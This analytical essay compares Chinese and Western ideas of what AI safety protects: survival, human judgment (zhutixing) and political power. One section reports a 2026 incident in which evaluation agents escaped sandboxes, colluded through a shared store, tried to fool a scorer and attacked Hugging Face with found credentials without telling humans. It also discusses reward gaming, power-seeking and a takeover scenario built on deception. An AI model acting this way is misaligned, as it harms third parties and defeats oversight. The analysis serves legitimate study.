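# Chinese and Western ideas of what AI safety protects: survival, human judgment and political power

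## What is being compared: terms, speakers and dates

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The phrase is common in both China and the West, but people often differ over what they want to keep safe. In the West, especially the United States, much of the debate about advanced AI is about survival. A system far more capable than people might escape their control and kill them, or leave them permanently powerless. Much Chinese writing has a wider concern, that people should keep setting goals, judging and acting for themselves, which Chinese writers call 主体性 (*zhutixing*, "subjectivity"). It is also concerned that political power should stay with those who rightly hold it, which in official doctrine means the Communist Party.

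That contrast is a hypothesis, and some evidence counts against it. In September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* described an American debate about whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could threaten humanity, and said Chinese policymakers mostly see a powerful but governable technology. But the article also cites an official Chinese framework from 2024 that does not rule out that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. Some Western writers fear that people will lose power gradually, without a machine revolt. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them.

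### What a framing is

A framing is the choice of what counts as the problem, its cause and its remedy. One event that could be framed in different ways occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Someone who fears for the species would call this an early sign that people may lose the power to stop their machines. They would blame capability growing faster than control, and their remedy would be to slow down or stop. A security ministry would see networks that the state has to defend. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security, according to CNA. A critic who cares most about human judgment would begin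 earlier, with the people who handed over a task and stopped checking, and would want a person to make the final decision and answer for it. Under a policy on agents that three Chinese government bodies issued in May 2026, users should likewise learn what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say.

All three descriptions can be true of the same break-in. An official who talks about infrastructure may also believe that extinction is a risk, so his words are weak evidence of what he believes, though better evidence of which remedy he will fund.

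### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or can do so only with extreme difficulty.

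In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote four US senators who admitted that there was no wide agreement on the definition of AGI or the threshold for reaching it. The phrase "loss of control" is clear but covers problems of very different scales. The Chinese policy of May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and other security risks of agents, whereas the phrase can also refer to an AI system trying to seize power.

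Existential risk is the most disputed of the four, and the dispute is about the second half of its definition, a drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes existential catastrophes as those from which humanity could never recover. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant school measures such a catastrophe by the vast quantity of value lost, and that it relies on ethical assumptions (utilitarian, transhumanist and focused on the far future) that most people do not share. This matters for the comparison with China because, unlike extinction, a drastic loss of prospects means different things to people with different views of what those prospects are. Someone who values self-government could include a future in which people survive but decide nothing. On that reading, the Western term already covers part of the supposedly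 Chinese concern.

Chinese writers translate "existential risk" in several ways. 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*), which Wasil and Durgin used as a search term, literally means "survival risk". Yao and Zhang (2024), in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, write 生存性风险, roughly "risk bearing on survival". 存在风险 (*cunzai fengxian*), "existence risk", is also used and sounds more philosophical. *Shengcun* suggests staying alive, so a reader who knows only the Chinese word may miss that existential risk also covers lost prospects. Yao and Zhang, however, extend the idea to the present, treating today's social problems with algorithms and employment as the current stage of a risk that could end in extinction. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, divides the vocabulary by discipline, with an "existential problem" for philosophers, "ontological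 risk" for social scientists and "catastrophic risk" for natural scientists. A count of how often Chinese authors mention "existential risk" will therefore depend heavily on which of these terms it includes.

### *Anquan*: safety, security or both

Chinese uses the same term, 人工智能安全, for "AI safety" and "AI security", because *anquan* (安全), its last two characters, covers both English words. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, a proposal to fellow engineers, the Wuhan University computer scientist Zhao (2026) distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that the system does to its surroundings through faults, poor performance or foreseeable misuse, while security concerns harm that something in the surroundings, usually an adversary, does to the system.

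Safety and security interact. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and changes the car's perception settings. This security failure invalidates the safety claim. Zhao argues that if the review papers describe both kinds of problem as *anquan*, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not who might attack or how well the signature check works. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use 安保 (*anbao*) for security, without changing the names of existing laws and standards.

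In politics the word reaches further. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in an online dictionary of Chinese political terms, explains that "comprehensive national security" covers politics, the economy and culture, and that its primary goal is to protect the Party's rule. A translator who picks one English word therefore loses something every time:

- "Safety" hides the politics. A draft national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, sounds in English like a text about accidents. Its American translators felt obliged to add a note that it mainly aims to stop AI from producing content the Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. The Chinese title contains *anquan* twice, once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety".
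- "Security" hides the machine that goes wrong by itself. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) has "security" even in a passage about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking's warnings, which an English reader would file under safety.

This ambiguity has led to disagreement over a pledge on *anquan* that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. The English version calls it "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, read the pledge as a sign of surprising agreement with Western developers about catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this. Ten of the signatories contributed to a standard that lists violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks, so the pledge probably means political security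 first. There is good evidence that *anquan* includes political content for these companies, but that doesn't mean it excludes catastrophic risk, since a company can test for both.

Context often shows whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, noted that the phrase appeared alongside food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosafety, while AI-generated content was in a different section. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but did not determine which ones. Where the context is unclear, Sheehan writes "safety/security".

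Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, make the stronger claim that American, European and Chinese officials all say "safety" but govern different things. They measured how strongly words cluster within fifteen-word stretches of official texts from 2023 to 2025, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that two words always occur together. The closest neighbour of *anquan* was "stability" (0.242), that of American "safety" was "robustness" (0.383), and that of European "safety" was "health" (0.517). The general direction of these differences is plausible, but the evidence is thin. "Evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225) score almost as high as "stability", and "society", which Guo and Zhang had predicted would be another close neighbour, is not among the top five. *Anquan* also means both "safety" and "security", so its neighbours were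 bound to be more mixed than those of "safety" alone. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that English is one of the few languages that separate the two ideas, so the single Chinese word is a poor basis for inferring a national philosophy.

### Who speaks for China

The history of one phrase illustrates how Chinese statements rank in authority. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology called on people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan regards that document as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi Jinping put almost the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, making them a principle of the top leadership. On 19 November 2026 he repeated the point to Donald Trump in person, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets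 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Xi's speeches and the collective decisions of the Party leadership have the most authority, but they are short and general, so lower officials must interpret what they require. After the Third Plenum, an official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, cited the dangers of large models.

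Ministries and regulators come next, because companies must obey their rules. The most important for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. A company must file a model with the CAC before it can lawfully launch the model. But several agencies compete for the lead on AI, and a text from one may not commit the others.

*Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal of theory, and the *People's Daily* carry the Party line to officials, but an article's authority depends on who wrote it. A speech by Xi in *Qiushi* states his own position, whereas a professor's essay there shows only that the editors found it acceptable. State media in English carry less authority and mix genres such as interviews and editorials. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) is an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who wants safety to come first.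 The editors attached a notice that the views were not necessarily theirs. Seven months later an editorial, which unlike the interview represents the paper's view, dismissed American calls for moderation as a "coordinated play".

Standards bodies supply the technical detail. The committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* in 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the body behind the framework's successor China's most influential on AI standards. Such documents show what specialists have persuaded officials to consider, but their content can change before it becomes binding. In a 2024 text, TC260 told providers to be careful with models able to deceive people or replicate themselves, but the first draft of the more authoritative national standard omitted long-term risks.

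Laboratories and academics have no power to commit the state. Compared with their American counterparts, company heads in China take less part in public argument and senior scientists take more, since they fill the government's advisory bodies. Gao Wen, who warned in a 2021 paper that an unchecked intelligence explosion (a very fast rise in capability as AI improves itself) would end in catastrophe, has led a Politburo study session on AI. The newsletter logogram, in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, argues that Chinese intellectual debate helps shape policy, and that not all policy comes from Xi. The China AI Safety and Development Association handles dealings with foreigners, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-styled counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Because scholars work under political limits, their silence about Party power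 is poor evidence of what they think of it.

### Who speaks for the West

"The West" has no common government and no equivalent of Xi. The European Union has the firmest official position, because its AI Act is binding law and rests on product rules and fundamental rights. The American position can change with the president. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the American texts in Guo and Zhang's collection, in January 2025. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that he vowed in Shenzhen in November 2026 to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not in its technical sense. Statements by individual members of Congress are not binding. Britain matters mainly through its institute for testing frontier models, which the government renamed from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute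 in February 2025 to stress national security and crime. The two names usually have the same Chinese translation.

Companies are more prominent in the AI policy debate in the United States than in China. American executives testify in Congress and dominate much of the debate, and their companies have products to sell. Employees may go further than executives do. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. This was a personal estimate, not company policy.

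Researchers and campaigners give the starkest warnings. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* says that experts who speak of extinction mean the death of everyone on Earth. These groups do not speak for the whole field, let alone governments. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but ranks other harms as more urgent.

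These differences in rank affect the contrast. CNA compared a *debate* in the United States with the views of *policymakers* in China, and that mismatch may explain a good part of the gap. Wasil and Durgin compared experts and officials from both countries and found shared worries about intelligence explosions and loss of control. Because they looked only for statements acknowledging such dangers, their comparison shows that these worries exist in both countries but not how common they are.

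### Chronology, 2023 to November 2026

- 2023: Leading AI researchers and company heads sign a statement that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
- October 2023: Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- November 2023: China, the United States and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI in Britain.
- July 2024: The Third Plenum calls for a system to oversee AI *anquan*.
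- September 2024: China publishes its first AI Safety Governance Framework.
- February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute, and China launches its own network for AI safety and development.
- September 2025: The CAC releases an expanded version of the framework.
- September 2026: American AI executives call for slower frontier development, and Trump and Xi meet in Washington.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year by the count of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

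## The argument that superintelligence could end human control or human life

### From I. J. Good to the warnings of September 2026

The argument predates the present AI industry. The British statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The modern argument is mostly about whether anyone can meet that condition, although Yudkowsky leaves it out when he quotes the passage at the start of a long study of intelligence explosions.

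The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system that must far surpass people in fields including science, social skills and "general wisdom". A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays. The definition covers only performance, so such a system could run on one computer, a network or even cultured brain tissue.

Bostrom also invented the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn everything it could reach, including people, into paperclips, without hating anyone. According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), he wanted to correct the habit of picturing such machines as very clever human mathematicians.

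In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement left out how AI might cause extinction and how to reduce the risk, so people who disagreed about both could sign.

In October 2025, a statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The preamble to this Western appeal listed the loss of freedom, dignity and control among the dangers, as well as extinction.

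On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, agreed with him and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. NDTV quotes a further comment in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he worried about a superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. Top OpenAI leaders, including Sam Altman, had issued their own warnings a few days before, and within the week Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

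### The six premises

People state the argument in many ways, but most versions rely on these claims:

1. AI can surpass people in every field that matters.
2. AI that improves itself could make this happen fast.
3. The goals of such a system may differ from ours.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down.
5. In a conflict, the more capable system would win.
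6. People could not undo the loss.

### Can AI surpass people, and how fast?

Human brains evolved under tight limits on size and energy, so there is no obvious reason they should be the most capable minds possible. An essay in the American magazine Persuasion rejects the first premise, arguing that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, and comes in kinds that don't fit on one scale. A program that passes the bar exam may still be a bad lawyer, since a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. That is a good reason to distrust test scores, but the premise doesn't require a single scale. A system better than anyone at hacking, research, persuasion and planning would be dangerous whether or not people called it intelligent.

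The second premise is about how fast AI could improve itself. Suppose that each generation of AI designs a successor twice as capable as itself. If the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the one before (6 months, then 3, then 1.5), any number of steps will fit into two years. If each later step instead takes one and a half times as long as the one before (18 months, then 27), because researchers make the easy discoveries first, progress slows. Yudkowsky treats this as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement a system gets from using its intelligence to improve itself.

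Critics expect the returns from self-improvement to fall. The *Persuasion* essay points out that programs have long helped to write other programs, and that nearly every real process eventually stops improving. New ideas also need testing on chips, which take time to make. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. These are good reasons to doubt confident predictions about timing. But progress could level off far above human ability, and then the other premises would still apply. Slow progress would mainly give people more time to notice and fix problems.

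### Would its goals conflict with ours?

Bostrom begins his case for the third premise with the origin of motives. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, because evolution favours creatures that do. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

This is a practical problem because developers can't write a model's goals into it line by line. They reward behaviour instead, and the model may learn something that earns the reward but isn't what they wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to collect the same targets over and over without finishing.

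The *Persuasion* essay calls it preposterous that machines would develop their own goals and decide to exterminate a troublesome humanity. But the premise requires only that a machine do what its training rewarded, as the boat program did, not that it rebel. A better objection is that today's models absorb much of human morality from human writing, and a superintelligence would surely understand that nobody wants to be turned into paperclips. Defenders of the argument reply that a system can understand a wish without caring about it. Bostrom adds that it would have little reason to adopt better goals later, because it would judge any change by its existing goals.

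The fourth premise explains why a harmless goal could become dangerous. A paperclip machine can make more paperclips if it has more steel, and none if someone turns it off. A machine trying to cure cancer would also benefit from more resources and need to stay on, so either machine might seek power without being designed to. One proposed solution is to give AI limited goals. A system that wants a hundred paperclips by Friday gains little from taking over the steel industry, and developers could also train it to accept being shut down. Defenders of the premise reply that even a limited goal gives a system reason to take extra precautions, such as guarding the finished paperclips, and that nobody knows whether such training would still work on a system much cleverer than its trainers. The premise is most plausible for systems that plan over long periods, and much less so for a program that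 answers one question and stops.

### Could people resist or recover?

AI researchers rarely explain how software could kill people, according to the blog Noahpinion, because they assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way. The blog suggests that an AI could design a virus and order it from a laboratory. Many biologists doubt that any AI could design a virus capable of wiping out humanity without much better biological data. Noahpinion tells readers to ignore these biologists because experts often underestimate what AI can do in their field. This reply is weak because a virus has to work in living bodies, and intelligence alone cannot supply the results of experiments that nobody has done.

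Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, denies that one system would overpower everyone else. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast interview. He argues that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will block such attacks as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. His argument depends largely on whether the assistants stay loyal to their owners, which is the same problem as in the third premise.

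On the sixth premise, Koçak and colleagues contrast LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more while rewriting itself, with no chance to try again after a disaster. LeCun expects gradual development, with countermeasures after each breakthrough. Yampolskiy argues convincingly that nobody can guarantee safety forever, but that doesn't make disaster likely, since most bugs are not fatal. LeCun's approach works only if the early failures are small enough for people to survive and learn from.

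### The Hugging Face incident as evidence

The break-in of July 2026 began as a test of how well AI agents could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag". Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), with weaker safeguards than in its public products.

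On 8 July an AI agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders in a shared software store and that other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

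Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automatic scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool it. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face on the open internet. The next day others uploaded malicious datasets and ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

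METR's team concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The team used AI to sort the reasons stated by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, allowing more than one reason per agent. The AI found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66. The team did not check this sorting closely. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Neither account describes a wish to harm people.

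The incident is good evidence for the third premise, that an AI system's goals can depart from what people intended. Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, but over 90 per cent of those already active on the board joined the attack. One agent refused, and a few considered telling a human, but none did.

The evidence on the fourth premise, about resources and shutdown, is mixed. The agents gathered credentials and administrator rights that would be useful for almost any purpose, which fits the premise. But some risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to avoid shutdown. The shared project continued after individual runs ended, because agents running out of time passed their notes to others.

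The incident is much weaker evidence for the remaining premises. The agents showed skill in one field, hacking, and did not build better AI. People also regained control. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI later stopped the runs and locked the main model away. But OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on earlier signs. Poor supervision may explain as much of the incident as the agents' ability does.

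LeCun's hope that AI systems will hold each other in check looks weaker after July, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart quickly began working together. The investigators themselves relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had only six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential details.

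Cotra, one of the three, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Her impression was that, compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagines agents that hide inside an AI company, recruit each new model and end up running the company. To do that, they would have to deceive people for a long time. The agents in July rarely tried to deceive people because they were trying to fool the scorer, but Cotra thinks they could easily have deceived people if that had been their aim.

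### What experts estimate

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, respondents gave a median answer of 5 per cent. In another version of the question, which specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10 per cent. Noahpinion puts the averages at between 15 and 20 per cent, higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

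The second question describes only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster, so its probability should be no higher than the first. Its figure was twice as high, which suggests that many answers were rough guesses. Both questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so the survey can't show how many researchers expect people to die and how many expect them to lose power.

Skilled forecasters give much lower numbers. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predictions, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent. The median for experts was 3 per cent. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, gave a personal estimate of above 10 per cent within ten years and did not publish a calculation with it.

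Small disagreements about the premises can produce large differences in the overall probability. Without the premise about speed, which isn't essential, there are five. If someone thinks each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent.

### Western critics of the scenario

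Koçak and colleagues studied what divides optimists from pessimists about existential risk. They used language models to extract 209 conclusions on the subject from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast; 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and broadly agree on what AI can do today, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. In debates about AI and human relationships, values and definitions mattered more. Podcast guests don't represent the West as a whole, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing it with China, because someone who plays down extinction may care just as much about survival but think the danger unlikely.

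The *Persuasion* essay dismisses the scenario as a familiar science fiction plot. Good had already noticed the connection, but thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, though seeing a disaster in films may make it more believable. The essay also argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for instance by developing vaccines, and that a ban would give up such benefits. These benefits are a real reason against a ban, but they don't make loss of control any less likely.

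Others accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that favours established companies, according to Axios. Coxon had little to gain from exaggerating, since he left two months before his shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. This makes it more likely that he was sincere, but his forecast could still be wrong.

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but want to deal with present harms first, arguing that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and misinformation. Some remedies can address both concerns, such as independent testing, which the *Persuasion* essay also supports. But a ban on superintelligence would not fix a biased hiring system already in use, and governments have limited time and money.

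### Who controls an AI that stays under control

If engineers solved the problem, a superintelligence would do exactly what its controllers asked. Good wanted the machine to tell "us" how to keep it under control, but he didn't say who "us" was. It could be a company, an elected government or a dictator. In each case people would survive, but most of them might have no say in how the controllers used the machine.

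Some of the people giving these warnings also worry about this. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports Coxon's view that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. Noahpinion describes AI leaders who are each racing to make sure the dominant AI is their own, which they consider the safest. The 2025 statement would give the public a say in whether anyone builds a superintelligence, but not in who controls it afterwards.

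Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", so even well-meaning controllers might hand over more and more decisions to a system that judged better than they did. People could gradually lose power this way without the AI ever disobeying.

The argument that superintelligence threatens human survival can't settle who should control it. Noahpinion notes that some people fear a superintelligence under Chinese control more than superintelligence in general. They worry about which government would rule, and would still worry if every machine were perfectly obedient.

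## Human subjectivity and judgment in Chinese writing on AI

Even an obedient AI could leave people with less and less to decide. Chinese writers have this danger in mind when they defend *zhutixing*, or subjectivity.

### What *zhutixing* means

In philosophy a subject (主体, *zhuti*) is someone who knows and acts, and an object (客体, *keti*) is whatever the subject knows or acts on. *Zhutixing* is people's status as subjects, who set goals, judge and act. A common variant, 人的主体地位 ("people's position as the subject"), stresses that people rank above their tools. The English word "subjective" can also mean "biased", but Chinese has a separate word for that, 主观 (*zhuguan*).

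Several other ideas are close to *zhutixing*, but someone could have any of them and still lose subjectivity:

| Idea | Meaning | How someone could have it without subjectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (自主性) | Choosing free of other people's control | A woman freely lets an app choose her job, her flat and her friends |
| Agency (能动性) | The power to act and change things | A courier rides all day, but an app sets his route and deadlines |
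| Consciousness (意识) | Having experiences | A patient is wide awake while a machine makes every decision about his care |
| Human oversight (人类监督) | An arrangement that lets a person check or stop a system | A clerk approves 400 loan decisions in eight hours, 72 seconds each, and forms no view on any of them |

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had agency in this sense, but whether they had subjectivity depends on the definition. In *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系* (2026), a paper on Marx's theory of machinery, Wang Yaqi quotes Yin Jie's definition of subjectivity as a potential capacity for action that includes having goals and acting autonomously. The agents would probably meet that definition. Many other Chinese authors reserve the word for people, because they also expect a subject to have consciousness, values or moral responsibility.

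Chinese writers also disagree about who the subject is. Li Yingqi (2021), in *超级连接、规训权力与数字生命政治*, means a person with relationships, rights and desires. Li Xiaotong, in *中国式现代化的人民主体性向度及其文明意义*, means the people as a whole, who make history, judge its value and enjoy its benefits. Deng Jia (2025), in *数字文明主体性的理论审视*, quotes Xi Jinping's call to consolidate "cultural subjectivity", where the subject is a culture. The individual and collective meanings can conflict. If a city voted to let an algorithm award housing benefits, the people as a whole would have decided, but an applicant the algorithm rejected might have nobody to argue with.

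### The Marxist argument

Deng teaches at the Central Party School, which trains officials, and Wang Yaqi teaches at a university school of Marxism. Many other authors who write about *zhutixing* hold similar posts. They share a framework and often quote the same passages from Marx, so their agreement is weaker evidence of Chinese opinion than agreement among the same number of independent papers would be.

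The argument starts from Marx's remark that nature does not build machines. Because people build them, machines embody human labour and knowledge. A power loom, for example, contains much of what generations of weavers knew. Marx called a society's shared knowledge its "general intellect".

The computer scientist Yang Jianlei calls AI "objectified labour", an extension of human intelligence that has no consciousness, value judgment or moral responsibility of its own. The essay appeared in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More Of?", 2026), a forum in *Hongqi Wengao* ("Red Flag Manuscripts"). The journal publishes theory and comes from the publisher of *Qiushi*, but its editors offered the forum's essays for readers' reference, not as policy.

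Yuan Wei (2021), in *人工智能*, defends this step more fully. He argues that people are made human by practice (实践), purposeful work that changes both the world and the worker. A builder has a house in mind before laying the first brick, can invent something new and knows what he is doing. AI only carries out instructions or algorithms. The program AlphaGo, for example, beat a world champion at Go without knowing that it was playing.

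The next step in the argument is the Marxist idea of alienation, which Chen Yun (2026), in *AI 时代的数智治理*, defines as a state in which people's own products and technologies dominate them, so that they lose their subjectivity and freedom. A hand weaver decides how fast to work and how to mend a broken thread. When a factory owner installs power looms, the machine sets the pace and the weaver watches it. Wang Yaqi describes this as a fall from master of the machine to its assistant. The loom dominates the weaver without any will of its own, because the owner uses it to pursue profit.

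Chen Yun finds something similar in the work of couriers, where algorithms now control their movements. If a delivery company also uses data from its couriers' journeys to shorten their deadlines, the couriers have helped to build the system that makes them work faster.

The conclusion is that people must remain the subject, and that the way to ensure this is to change who owns AI and what it is for. Yuan expects that when AI replaces workers, a capitalist economy will put them out of work and a socialist economy will give them free time. Deng blames the threat to subjectivity on "the logic of capital" and proposes better institutions, limits on technology and education in values.

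The most doubtful step is Yuan's claim that AI cannot rule people because it cannot engage in practice. He wrote in 2021 that AI could not invent anything, but Wang Yaqi mentions a drug designed with AI that has reached mid-stage clinical trials. AI might also be able to rule people even if it still has no purposes of its own. Yuan accepts that a loom with no purposes can dominate workers when capital is behind it, and the boat-race program went wrong without understanding what it was doing.

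Capital also explains only part of the problem. A judge in a public court or a doctor in a state hospital can stop thinking and follow the computer because that is easier, even if nobody profits. Yuan says China's socialism gives it an unmatched advantage in avoiding the main risks, but Chinese AI companies compete for customers too, and a state could take decisions away from people as easily as a company could.

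Finally, the fact that people made AI does not prove that they should keep authority over it. Parents make children without gaining a right to rule them forever. The argument also needs a premise about what is good for people, which Marxists supply with the ideal of free and all-round human development. On that view, making decisions is part of a good life, and someone who never exercises judgment lacks that part even if he is comfortable.

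### Do these authors reject the fear of extinction?

Some Chinese writers question fears that AI itself will destroy or replace humanity. Yuan responds to Stephen Hawking's warning about human extinction by arguing that such fears treat AI as a kind of person with greater abilities. He sees the real danger in wars between capitalist states, in which AI weapons might lead humanity to destroy itself. Yang Jianlei calls panic about machines replacing humanity a "fog" that could lead to strategic misjudgment. Wang Yaqi considers talk of silicon life replacing carbon life exaggerated.

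But Yuan's other main target is a Chinese philosopher, Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had warned that AI could bring an irreparable end to humanity, or at least to human history. Wang Yaqi does not dismiss the danger altogether, since she also says the greatest threat would be an AI that became self-aware and took control of people.

Chen Yun worries about both human extinction and the loss of human subjectivity. She describes a social network where AI agents talk to each other and people may only watch. By 2 February 2026 it had more than 1.53 million registered agents, some of which complained about their owners. She treats the complaints as a possible sign of an awakening self. They are weak evidence of one, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of complaints about bosses. She also asks people to observe how they are changing, and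 warns that they could lose their subjectivity through dependence on AI long before any machine attacked them.

Calling AI a tool also has a practical use, because an official who believes that AI will always be a tool has less reason to slow its development. Much of Yang Jianlei's essay is about chips, electricity and industrial data, and how China can build AI without relying on foreign technology.

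### What losing judgment involves

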